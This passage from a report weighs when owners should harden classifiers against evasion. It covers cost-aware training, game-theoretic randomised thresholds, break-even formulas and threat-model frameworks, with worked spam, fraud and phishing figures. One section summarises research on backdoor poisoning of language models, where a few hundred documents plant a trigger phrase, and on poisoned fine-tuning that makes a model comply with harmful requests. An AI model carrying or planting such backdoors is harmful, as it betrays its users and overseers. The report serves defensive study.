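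The owner first sorts the cost of raising each feature, and separately the cost of lowering it, into four classes: negligible, low, medium and high. Money is one consideration. Others are whether the change would break the attack and whether it would look suspicious, as when an account sends more tweets than 99% of users. Each class has a maximum change, and together these limits form a box around every training example x:

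xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + hⱼ

Here x′ is the manipulated version, and lⱼ and hⱼ are how far the attacker can lower or raise feature j.

Ordinary training tries many questions at each branch of a tree and keeps the one that best separates good examples from bad. For each question, the cost-aware version finds the examples that could cross the threshold without leaving their boxes. It puts each of these on whichever side worsens the question's score, then compares questions by their worst-case scores. In an illustration with six examples, the ordinary threshold gets all six right without an attack and four under attack, while the cost-aware threshold gets five right in both cases.

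Chen and colleagues first tested the algorithm without any cost estimates on four data sets: two biomedical, one from a neural network competition and one of handwritten digits. With one common type of ensemble, an attacker had to change inputs 2.78 times as much, on average, to fool the classifier as with ordinary training, and 1.25 times as much as with the best earlier method.

They then applied cost estimates to 186,526 malicious tweets and 236,146 harmless ones, all containing links. The model used 25 features of the account, the tweet, and the chain of redirects behind the link. Three of these were expensive to manipulate. Changing two of them would have required more "bulletproof" servers, whose operators ignore complaints. The third was the geographical distance the chain covered, which is hard for spammers to control when they use hijacked machines around the world.

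The researchers trained 19 models with different boxes and calculated the minimum cost of evading each one for an attacker who knew everything about it. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that the attack cost under ordinary training is 1.

| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Equal bound, small | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8.0 |
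| Equal bound, large | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 |
| Cost-aware, small box | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware, medium box | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |
| Cost-aware, largest box | 93.85% | 9.62% | 3.4 |

The headline result, the 10.6-fold increase, came with about 2,900 false alarms among the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test set, up from about 630. The small box looks like a better trade-off, with nearly the same protection and half as many false alarms. The large equal bound raised the cost of evasion the most, but the model flagged almost one in eight harmless tweets. Cost-aware training therefore provides moderate protection with fewer false alarms, and training against a more capable attacker can even make the model easier to evade.

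The attack costs in the table are relative weights, not dollar amounts. A change to a low-cost feature counts twice as much as the same change to a negligible-cost one, a medium-cost feature counts four times as much, and the attacker cannot change high-cost features. The simulated attacker also uses the same cost estimates as the owner. The result held under three other sets of weights, with the cost of evading the model with the medium box still roughly seven to nine times that of evading the ordinary one.

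### Budgets that follow the gain

A box lets the attacker push every feature to its limit at once, without adding up the bill. It also treats every success as equally valuable, although a thief gains far more from a $2,000 fraud than from a $15 one. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, address both problems. They add up the costs of all the changes into a total, c(x, x′), and define two attackers:

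- A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every example, so c(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- A utility-bounded attacker wants a profit of at least τ. If an example is worth g(x), this attacker will spend up to ε(x) = g(x) − τ on it.

In Kireev and colleagues' card-fraud test, faking a different type of device costs $0.10, a new email address costs $0.20 and another type of payment card costs $20. A cost-bounded thief with $10 never buys a card. A utility-bounded thief who wants at least $5 in profit won't buy one for a $15 fraud, but would pay up to $1,995 to get a $2,000 fraud through. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection, as in the expected-payoff formula, but their experiments use the transaction amount alone as the gain.

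The training method is a version of adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

min_θ max_{x′: c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x)} ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)

The inner step searches the changes within the attacker's budget for the one, x′, that most increases the model's loss ℓ. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. For the cost-bounded attacker, ε(x) is the same for every example.

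Finding the attacker's best real change can take thousands of queries per example, which is too slow for training. The researchers therefore let categories blend during training, so that a payment can be 70% credit card and 30% debit card. They use the gradient to choose changes, then reduce those changes to fit the attacker's budget. The simulated attacker can make any change within a real attacker's budget, plus some that are impossible in practice. This method requires a model with gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for the trees that Chen and colleagues studied.

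The tests used about 600,000 card transactions, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts. Without a defence, attacks on the neural network that detects card fraud worked for nearly every transaction and earned $125 on average.

Any hardened model should at least be more accurate than one that leaves out every feature the attacker can change. On the Twitter accounts, leaving those features out lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so the model needed nothing more elaborate. Accuracy fell further for card fraud, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing would give about 50%.

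Training against a cost-bounded attacker worked as long as the real attacker spent no more than the owner had assumed. But an attacker with $1,000 made a large profit against a model trained for a budget of $10. Assuming a budget of $30 made the fraud model so inaccurate that ignoring the three features worked better. Changing all three costs $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can change any of them and the model can't rely on them.

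For home loans, it mattered more whether the budget assumed in training rose with the attacker's potential gain. A model trained against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit cut the attack success rate by 40% without losing accuracy. Training with an equal budget for every application gave little protection against utility-bounded attackers. When that budget was $4,000, these attackers made a higher average profit than they did against the undefended model. Kireev and colleagues conclude that defences which treat all examples alike can leave a model weaker against attackers who care about value. An equal budget protects small and large loans equally, although a profit-seeking attacker will spend much more on a large one.

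However, the measure was average profit per successful attack, which can rise even when attackers earn less overall. Suppose 90 attacks earn $100 each and ten earn $10,000 each, for an average of $1,090. A defence that stops only the 90 small attacks raises the average to $10,000, while the total falls from $109,000 to $100,000. The higher average does not prove that the valuable applications became easier to attack, though it does mean the defence failed to stop some very profitable attacks.

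Utility-bounded training also helped against cost-bounded attackers, so it is the safer choice for an owner who doesn't know what the attacker wants.

### Choosing a threshold at random

Both methods produce a fixed model, and an attacker who learns its threshold can stay just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, treat the choice of threshold as a game. The attacker chooses how aggressively to attack and earns a reward R, minus a detection penalty L if flagged. The owner wants to minimise

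loss = attacker's payoff + ((1 − a)/a) · F · (share of honest users flagged)

where a is the share of users who are attackers and F is the cost of one false alarm. Dividing by a gives the loss per attacker.

Suppose one app in ten in an app store makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. Such an app can fake clicks at a low, medium or high rate, and earns $10, $20 or $30 respectively before the store reviews its traffic. A flagged attacker loses $25 in future income, and a false alarm costs the store $5. Among honest apps, 70% have a low click rate, 20% a medium one and 10% a high one.

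No fixed threshold is stable. If the store always flags only high rates, attackers choose the medium rate and earn $20. If it flags medium rates too, they switch to the low rate, and the store raises false alarms without catching any attackers. It would then do better to stop flagging, but attackers would respond by choosing the high rate.

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the store flags both medium and high rates 40% of the time, only high rates 40% of the time, and nothing 20% of the time.

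| Click rate | Honest apps | Attackers | Chance of being flagged | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 46% | 0% | $10 |
| Medium | 20% | 36% | 40% | $20 − $10 = $10 |
| High | 10% | 18% | 80% | $30 − $20 = $10 |

The attacker earns $10 whichever rate they choose, so knowing the odds doesn't help them. The store loses $17.20 per attacker, compared with $23.50 under the best fixed threshold, which flags medium and high rates.

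Two formulas give these percentages. Let rᵢ be the reward at level i. The store sets its threshold at level i with probability

βᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/L

This makes detection just likely enough to cancel the extra reward from moving up one level. Here it is 10/25 = 40% for both the medium and the high level. Attackers choose these levels with probability

αᵢ = ((1 − a)/a) · (F/L) · Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of honest apps at that level. At these levels attackers imitate honest behaviour, with twice as many at the medium rate as at the high one. The low rate takes the remaining attackers, and the store never flags it because there are too many honest apps there.

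A larger penalty lets the owner flag less often. If detection cost the attacker $40 instead of $25, the store would need to flag high rates only 50% of the time and medium rates 25%, and its loss would fall to $14.50.

Dritsoula and colleagues also tested how much a second feature would help the defender in a simulated attack on a computer network. It helped considerably while the attacker was unaware of it, but much less once the attacker knew about it and adapted. An owner who pays for new data should therefore expect the data to become less useful once attackers learn of it.

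In the model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This suits app stores and fake news, where detection comes late, but Dritsoula and colleagues say it does not fit an email filter, since blocked spam earns nothing. They also assume that the penalty is the same for every attack, that both sides know how honest users behave, and that each side chooses only once.

More recent work drops some of these restrictions. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study people, such as loan applicants, who change their own data to get a favourable decision. The owner announces a set of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. The best random mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier, because a fixed classifier is a mixture that always picks the same one.

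Suppose approval is worth $100 to an applicant, who can cheat to satisfy either of two classifiers for $70 or both for $130. If the owner always uses the first classifier, cheating earns the applicant $30. If the owner picks between them at random, satisfying one gives a 50% chance of approval, which is worth $50, less than the $70 it costs. Satisfying both costs more than approval is worth, so the applicant has no reason to cheat. If cheating were much cheaper, the applicant would satisfy both, and if it were much more expensive, even a fixed classifier would deter it. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern on three tabular data sets, where mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when cheating had an intermediate cost. Adding more trees helped little.

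Keeping a fixed classifier secret sometimes worked better than randomising, but only until applicants shared a few observations. Randomising kept its advantage because applicants can't predict the next draw, even if they know the odds.

Retries are still a problem, because a spammer with cheap accounts can resubmit the same post until a lenient classifier is drawn. An owner could prevent this by keeping the same randomly drawn classifier for a week, but attackers could then learn it as they would any fixed classifier.

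### When the cost estimates are wrong

To train a classifier against an attacker who counts costs, its owner has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains. Kireev and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They took some prices from darknet markets and assumed others, such as $100 to transfer a car temporarily to a loan applicant. An owner can err on the safe side by using the lowest plausible cost, but this usually sacrifices more accuracy.

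*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) bases the cost of a change on how long it takes a phisher to make. A change that can be made within a day has a cost of one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up a website's traffic, has a cost of four. Time is a sensible measure because half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours.

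Researchers trained four common types of model on 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. The median cost of evasion was two units for every type, although the models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. Between 82% and 96% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions involved three features: the page's security certificate, where its links lead and where its forms send data.

The exact costs mattered little. Multiplying the costs of the low-cost features by two, three or four raised the median cost in proportion, but the same three features remained the most popular. Varying every cost at random by up to 20% left the median at two. A rough ranking of costs may therefore be enough for an owner to learn which features are weak.

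Allagan and colleagues go too far in concluding that no classifier can do better unless the owner changes the features or their costs. Their proof applies only to classifiers that an attacker can already evade with one low-cost change for a substantial share of pages. All four of their models had ordinary training, whereas cost-aware training teaches a model to rely less on features that can be changed at little cost.

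Training can also allow for uncertainty about costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) uses a range of possible costs that depends on the classifier. For instance, the weight a college gives to extracurricular activities may affect how easily applicants can inflate their test scores. In numerical experiments, a classifier trained this way was more accurate than one that ignored this dependence. The method reduces the need for judgement, but the owner still has to estimate the range and how it depends on the classifier.

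### Changes that nobody priced

If a spammer replaces a word with a synonym, a simple cost function counts both a deletion and an addition, although the swap barely affects the advertisement. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) uses a cost function that accounts for such substitutions. It also proposes a training loop that generates evasions, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. The loop works with almost any classifier and any model of the attacker. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the approach held up when the assumptions about the attacker were somewhat wrong, but it can still miss substitutions that the cost function's designer did not think of.

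The opposite mistake is to count changes that no attacker could make. *CaFA* (2025) points out that an attacker has to produce a real phishing page or program, while many tests alter only the list of numbers that describes it. Its attack searches for low-effort changes that also satisfy the constraints of the database.

These constraints can completely change the result of a test, as *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows with loan records. A loan's instalments have to match its terms, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. When the attack ignored these rules and impossible records were discarded afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful evasions remained. When the attack followed the rules from the start and changed only fields that a borrower controls, it produced an average of 2,832.3, under the same limit on the size of changes. An owner who ran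 only the first test would have thought the model almost impossible to evade.

On a set of online card transactions, attacks that followed the rules also succeeded more often, but restricting the attacker to fields that a customer can influence prevented most of the successful attacks. An owner therefore needs to know which records are possible and which fields an attacker controls. Adversarial training was the strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues tested, while trimming extreme values before classification did not protect models reliably.

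None of these studies tested a hardened model against real attackers. They simulated how an attacker would respond, using stored tweets, websites, loans and payments. A real spammer might find a cheaper trick, move to another network or give up, and stored data cannot show how often each would happen.

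## When is hardening a classifier worth its price?

A hardened classifier usually makes more mistakes on legitimate inputs than an ordinary one, whether or not anyone attacks it. If its owner can estimate how often attackers will try and how much harm each kind of mistake does, they can work out how much accuracy to give up for the protection.

### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues propose a simple model for this calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. A mistake on an honest input costs cₙ, and a mistake on an attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The average cost per input is then

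ordinary: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

hardened: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share gives

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

Hardening a classifier is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm from the extra mistakes it causes on honest inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this means z < pA, where z is the accuracy lost on honest inputs, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the accuracy before hardening. For example, if a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening must lower its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, which keeps it above 94.05%.

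The paper reaches the same rule, although its next two printed equations contain slips. One omits a factor of z, so with equal costs it would require pA = 1, which is possible only if every input is an attack and the model is perfect. The other has a minus sign that should be a plus. Raff and colleagues also write that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their rule implies the opposite because pA grows with accuracy.

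Hardening also costs money. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a hardened model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computing. If D is the extra expense per input, hardening pays only if a mistake costs more than D/(pA − z). Suppose ordinary training costs $1,000, hardening makes it 100 times as expensive, and the model handles ten million inputs before the owner replaces it. D is then about one cent. If accuracy (A) is 95%, attacks make up 1% of inputs (p), and hardening lowers accuracy by half a percentage point (z), a mistake must cost at least $2.20 for hardening to pay, which is a lot for a spam filter but very little for a bank.

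### When a missed attack costs more

Raff and colleagues recommend against hardening for most companies, but they acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank that lends to the wrong honest customer may get some of the money back, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a mistake on an attack costs r times as much as one on an honest input, the break-even loss becomes

z = rpA/(1 − p + rp)

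The table shows this loss in percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 87 |

With 1% attacks and r = 100, the owner could accept a loss of about 48 points of accuracy, which leaves a model that is right 47% of the time, because the ordinary model is so expensive to run under attack. If a mistake on an honest input costs $1, then 100 inputs cost the owner $4.95 in ordinary mistakes and $100 for the one successful attack, or $104.95 in total. Blocking everyone would cost $99. A hardened model with 90% accuracy on both honest inputs and attacks would cost $19.90.

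The recommendation against hardening therefore depends mostly on r. When attacks are rare, it depends roughly on the product of r and p, and an owner may not know either number to within a factor of ten.

### Hardened models still fail

In practice, hardened models make far more mistakes on attacks than on honest inputs. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, allow for this. Let Δacc be the accuracy that hardening loses on honest inputs and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. With equal costs, their rule is not to harden if the share of attacks is at most

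Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

In the main example, hardening lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the hardened model was better only when more than about 17% of inputs were attacks. For the same loss of accuracy, Raff and colleagues' rule would put the break-even point at 8.3%, because it assumes much better protection. In another example, hardening became worthwhile when attacks made up about 10% of inputs, and stronger hardening became the best choice only above 30%.

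Those models are several years old. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table applies Samsinger and colleagues' rule to the most robust model on each of three collections of photographs, assuming attacks always fool the ordinary model. For the last column, Δrob is multiplied by 100.

| Photographs | Best ordinary model | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, under attack | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, r = 100 |
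|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7% | 0.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32% | 0.5% |

Hardening now sacrifices less accuracy on the easiest task, but few services face an attack rate as high as 7%. Part of the loss comes from the models' design rather than from hardening. Across the four tests Bunzel used, hardened models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points, and an ordinary model of the same or a similar design by 3.5 to 17.5 points. An owner deciding what to deploy should still use the larger gap, since they could deploy the best ordinary model instead.

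Better training may not close the gap completely. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. It estimates that people would do no better, because some attacks change what the picture shows.

Theory is more encouraging about the accuracy lost to hardening. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if the model is flexible enough, the distance between the hardened model's boundary and the ideal one shrinks towards zero as the permitted change ε does. This distance does not translate directly into percentage points of accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems, a hardened model loses almost no accuracy if it is allowed errors on a small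 fraction of the possible changes. This approach should work well against random disturbances, but an attacker who can search for the remaining errors may find them.

These figures are all for attackers who keep their changes within ε. If real attackers blur a logo or crop a picture, Δrob could be close to zero, and then hardening would not be worth the loss, however large the share of attacks.

### Attackers choose the attack rate

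The main weakness of these break-even points is that they assume a fixed p, although attackers decide whether to attack and the owner's choices affect that decision. Suppose hardening would lower a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90%, and r is 10. By Raff and colleagues' model, hardening is worthwhile when attacks exceed 0.55% of inputs. If attacks make up 0.1% of inputs today, the owner should not harden the classifier. If someone then publishes a tool that makes the attack easy and the share rises to 1%, the owner should have hardened it, even though an audit of last year's inputs would have shown too few attacks to justify doing so.

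Samsinger and colleagues include the attacker's decision. Their attacker controls some share of the inputs and attacks if the success rate exceeds

(effort cost + failure cost)/(gain + failure cost)

Suppose a success earns $100 and each attempt takes $1 of effort. If failure costs nothing else, the attacker needs a success rate of 1% to break even. If failure also costs a $20 account, the attacker needs 17.5%, and if it costs $200, 67%. Samsinger and colleagues think penalties are negligible in practice, so attackers will attack every input they control. Whether the owner should harden the classifier then depends on the share of inputs that attackers control, which Samsinger and colleagues suggest could be as low as 1%.

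When failed attacks carry a substantial penalty, hardening can deter attackers as well as block individual attacks. Suppose it lowers the attacker's success rate from 90% to 50% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 87%. If a failed attack costs the attacker $20, the attacks continue, and hardening is worthwhile only when they make up more than 16.7% of inputs, assuming all of the owner's mistakes cost the same. If a failed attack costs $200, attacking is profitable before hardening but not after, so the attacks stop and the break-even share falls to 9.4%.

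A lack of attacks does not prove that the hardened model is unnecessary, because attackers would return if the owner switched back to the ordinary model, which is more accurate when nobody is attacking. In the equilibrium of Samsinger and colleagues' game, both sides choose at random. With these numbers, the owner uses the ordinary model 42.5% of the time, and attackers attack a sixth of all inputs, provided they control that many. The owner's average error rate is then 19%, compared with 13% if the owner always used the hardened model. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real opponents would settle into such an equilibrium, because a small change by either side would upset it.

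Deterrence works only if attackers know or soon discover that the model is hardened, and this knowledge also helps them. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks developed on surrogate models against a large set of image classifiers. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both ordinary. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary surrogate lowered accuracy by 49 points more than the best hardened surrogate did. Against hardened models, a hardened surrogate had an advantage of at least 4.6 points on average. On these figures, learning that the target is hardened helps an attacker with an ordinary surrogate, but much less than learning that the target is ordinary helps an attacker with a hardened one.

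### Which attacks are realistic?

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by method and by the attacker's knowledge to judge p for each kind. Besides evasion, they consider poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, and inversion, which means extracting the training data or a copy of the model from its answers.

| Attack | Minimal knowledge (black-box) | Some knowledge (grey-box) | Full knowledge (white-box) |
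|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success and may justify hardening the classifier. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but owners have good ways to stop them without hardening. "Impractical" attacks require so much information that it would cost too much to get, and "unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the owner is negligent.

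They argue that an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier usually has an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis, for example, could alter the medical record instead. Evasion with less knowledge is realistic because the attacker only has to submit inputs and observe the results. For inversion, they recommend differential privacy, which adds calculated randomness so that the answers reveal little about any one person in the data.

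These ratings describe an average company, and Raff and colleagues say they rest on the scenario and "our judgment". They are not based on measured attack rates. One of their own cases does not fit the table. The antivirus company Cylance installed its detector on customers' computers, where anyone could study it. The product contained a list for recognising trusted programs, and copying text from that list into malicious files made the detector accept them. This evasion relied on full knowledge of the detector but required no break-in. Raff and colleagues agree that hardening was one of the few workable remedies.

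### Poisoning and model theft since 2025

Raff and colleagues dismiss poisoning partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning can take very little data. They trained language models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked on every size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. When the researchers used poisoned examples to make an already trained model comply with harmful requests, the result again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

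Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complicated as stealing data. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a similar attack. Still, the amount of data an attacker would need is no longer a good reason to dismiss poisoning.

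Some people are also willing to try poisoning training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners faulty code to feed to the programs that collect training data. Its supporters want to damage AI systems, so the argument that attackers have better uses for their time does not apply to them. Nobody has shown that the project has damaged a model. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) mentions a covert trade in poisoning, but the document is an AI-generated summary of press reports.

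Raff and colleagues found no real poisoning attacks by outsiders with little or no inside knowledge. However, they excluded attacks that didn't use machine learning, even though the method makes no difference to the victim. One such attack was on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages in 2016.

They suggest digitally signing each training example together with its label, which reveals any later change. They acknowledge that a signature cannot reveal that an example was already bad when the owner collected it. Filtering may not catch this either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of poisoning that survived all 11 data-level defences tested. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also warn about poisoned models that companies download and build on.

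Calling poisoning unrealistic is too strong when a model is trained on public web pages or built on someone else's model, but reasonable when a company collects and labels its own data under supervision. Hardening against evasion would not help much in either case, because poisoning changes what the model learns.

On model theft, Raff and colleagues argue that a thief would find it easier to build a model independently, and that a copy always stays behind the original. Their example is a translation service with more than 100 languages, where a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to cover every pair. But Anthropic says three competitors generated 16 million exchanges with Claude, which suggests that copying an expensive model can be worthwhile at that scale. A company that is far behind may be happy to end up slightly behind. A thief who copies a classifier may only want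 a surrogate to practise on, as in the Proofpoint case, rather than a competing product.

### Should an owner plan for the strongest attacker?

Some security researchers hold that a defence should withstand the strongest possible attacker, because attacks become cheaper and secrets leak. Cylance's detector shows that secrecy may offer little protection once customers have the product. Attacks on surrogates may also be stronger than earlier tests suggested, since Fenaux and colleagues found that testing hardened models only with ordinary surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. An owner who waits for attacks will also remain exposed while training and testing a replacement.

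The best argument against hardening a model to perturbations within ε is that it lowers accuracy on honest inputs and may still leave the model open to a cruder attack. Leaks can also be a reason to change the model more often. Raff and colleagues note that even retraining every three months limits how long a stolen or reconstructed copy remains useful.

The opposing view is that defences cost money, so an owner should deal with likely attacks first. For the Chinese tax fraud, Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which would have stopped the prepared videos without any improvement to the face recognition model. They also cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to hardening. A company with one security engineer should probably have that person stop attackers from making unlimited free attempts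 before starting on adversarial training. Saxe argued similarly at Sophos.

Supporters of worst-case planning can answer that the attacks considered likely are only the ones people have noticed. Averages are also unreliable when a single failure could be disastrous. If one input in 100,000 is an attack and missing it does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even accuracy loss for a 95% accurate model is again about 48 points. An owner who underestimated the attack rate tenfold would calculate about 9 points instead.

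The two sides are partly answering different questions. An owner can test a classifier against the strongest attacker, learn how badly it fails, and still decide that hardening isn't worthwhile. Raff and colleagues come close to this position, but they expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their other security, and they want every company to include hardening in its long-term plan.

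The cost-based side is right about spam filters and most upload filters. Each miss does limited harm, the owner can change the model quickly, and accounts and rate limits make attacks slower and more expensive. The worst-case side is right about models that run on other people's devices, such as antivirus products and downloadable models, because attackers can practise in private for as long as they like. It is also right about weapons, because an enemy will try anything cheap, although hardening a weapon's classifier against perturbations within ε would not prepare it for an enemy who uses tyres or cardboard boxes to fool it.

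Banks, governments and companies that supply models to many others should plan for something closer to the worst case, as Raff and colleagues recommend. For a bank, r differs greatly between a $15 payment and a $2,000 one, so it may make sense to use a hardened model only for large payments. A passport office should assume that forgers know its morph detector well, which is one more reason to take the photographs itself. Hospitals are attractive targets too, but Raff and colleagues note that criminals currently attack them mainly with ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, so a hospital should fund backups before a hardened classifier.

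## How can detection and failure costs be written into a threat model?

An owner choosing a defence has to forecast how attackers will respond to it. A threat model that includes attackers' costs and possible losses makes this forecast possible. The main existing frameworks each supply only part of such a model.

### What existing frameworks cover

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a three-step scheme in which each step combines two ratings. The first step estimates the likelihood of an attack from the attacker's benefit and cost. An attack is rated very likely if the benefit is high and the cost is low, unlikely if the benefit is low and the cost is high, and likely otherwise. The second step combines this likelihood with the damage to the defender to give the risk. In the third, the defender uses the risk and the price of a countermeasure to decide whether to build it. The answer is "maybe"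 when both are high or both are low.

The scheme rightly separates the attacker's benefit from the defender's damage. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a criminal who gets ransomware past a detector and onto a customer's computers. If the customer pays the ransom, the criminal gains what the customer loses, but the company that sold the detector usually loses little because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses, the criminal gains nothing, but the customer still has to rebuild its systems, perhaps by paying the same company for help.

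The single rating for the attacker's cost is the weak point because it has to cover both the work of an attack and the penalty for being noticed. A spammer with a small benefit and a small cost is rated "likely", and so is a state for which both are large. A higher price for accounts could drive the spammer away but would hardly affect the state.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much more of the assessment. The owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Some ask, for example, how easily this person could manipulate the model's inputs or how severe a certain kind of wrong answer would be. Software combines the answers with success rates from published research on similar models and gives each type of attack a score from 0 to 10. For a model that ranks product reviews in an online shop, the highest score, 5.98, went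 to an attack in which someone submits many versions of a review and watches where each one appears in the list.

People who worked on the six systems in the trial agreed with the rankings, and three specialists rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. These are opinions about which attacks look serious, and the trial did not compare the scores with later attacks.

The questionnaire covers neither what the attacker would gain nor what they would lose if caught. Two people with the same access to a system therefore get the same score, even if one risks losing a free account and the other risks prison. The specialists noticed part of this gap and suggested a question about the number of queries, because monitoring makes attacks with many queries easier to detect.

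To update a score after hardening, FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the hardened model, but the old score already includes the success rate against the unhardened one. If hardening lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%, a score of 6.0 should fall to 2.25, but this method gives 1.8.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, classifies them by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a model's life at which the attack happens. It gives owners a common vocabulary but has no category for what the attacker could lose. Shapira and colleagues also point out that NIST's guidance leaves owners to decide which attacks to deal with first.

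An owner can use the MITRE ATLAS catalogue to find attack techniques they have overlooked, but cannot tell from its entries whether a technique would be worthwhile for a particular attacker.

RAND, a US research organisation, describes attackers' resources more concretely. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five levels of "operational capacity" and estimate how feasible 38 ways of stealing a model are for different categories of attacker. The highest level corresponds to roughly 1,000 leading experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The levels measure an attacker's resources but not its tolerance for risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to research secrets. It calls its framework conditional, meaning that it sets out the protection an owner probably needs against a given attacker,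 and the owner still has to work out which attackers to expect.

### A procedure in six steps

An owner can add the missing costs as follows:

1. List the types of attacker who would gain from a wrong label, and what each of them wants.
2. For each type, estimate the attack value, the effort cost, the chances of success and detection per attempt, and the detection penalty.
3. Mark each loss as replaceable or irreplaceable.
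4. Compare the attack with the easiest other route to the same goal.
5. Rank the attacks that remain by how often they are likely to succeed and how much harm each success does.
6. Test how far each estimate can move before the ranking or the choice of defence changes.

The first estimates can be rough, because the last step shows which of them are worth improving.

### Three attackers and one upload filter

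In this example, which uses invented figures, a social network filters uploaded images and bans an account after blocking ten of its images. New accounts cost $5. A spammer wants to advertise fake sunglasses, a fraud ring wants to advertise a bogus investment with a forged photograph of a celebrity, and a foreign intelligence service wants to spread a forged photograph of a candidate before an election.

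| | Spammer | Fraud ring | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack value of one success | $2 | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Chance of success per attempt | 30% | 10% | 20% |
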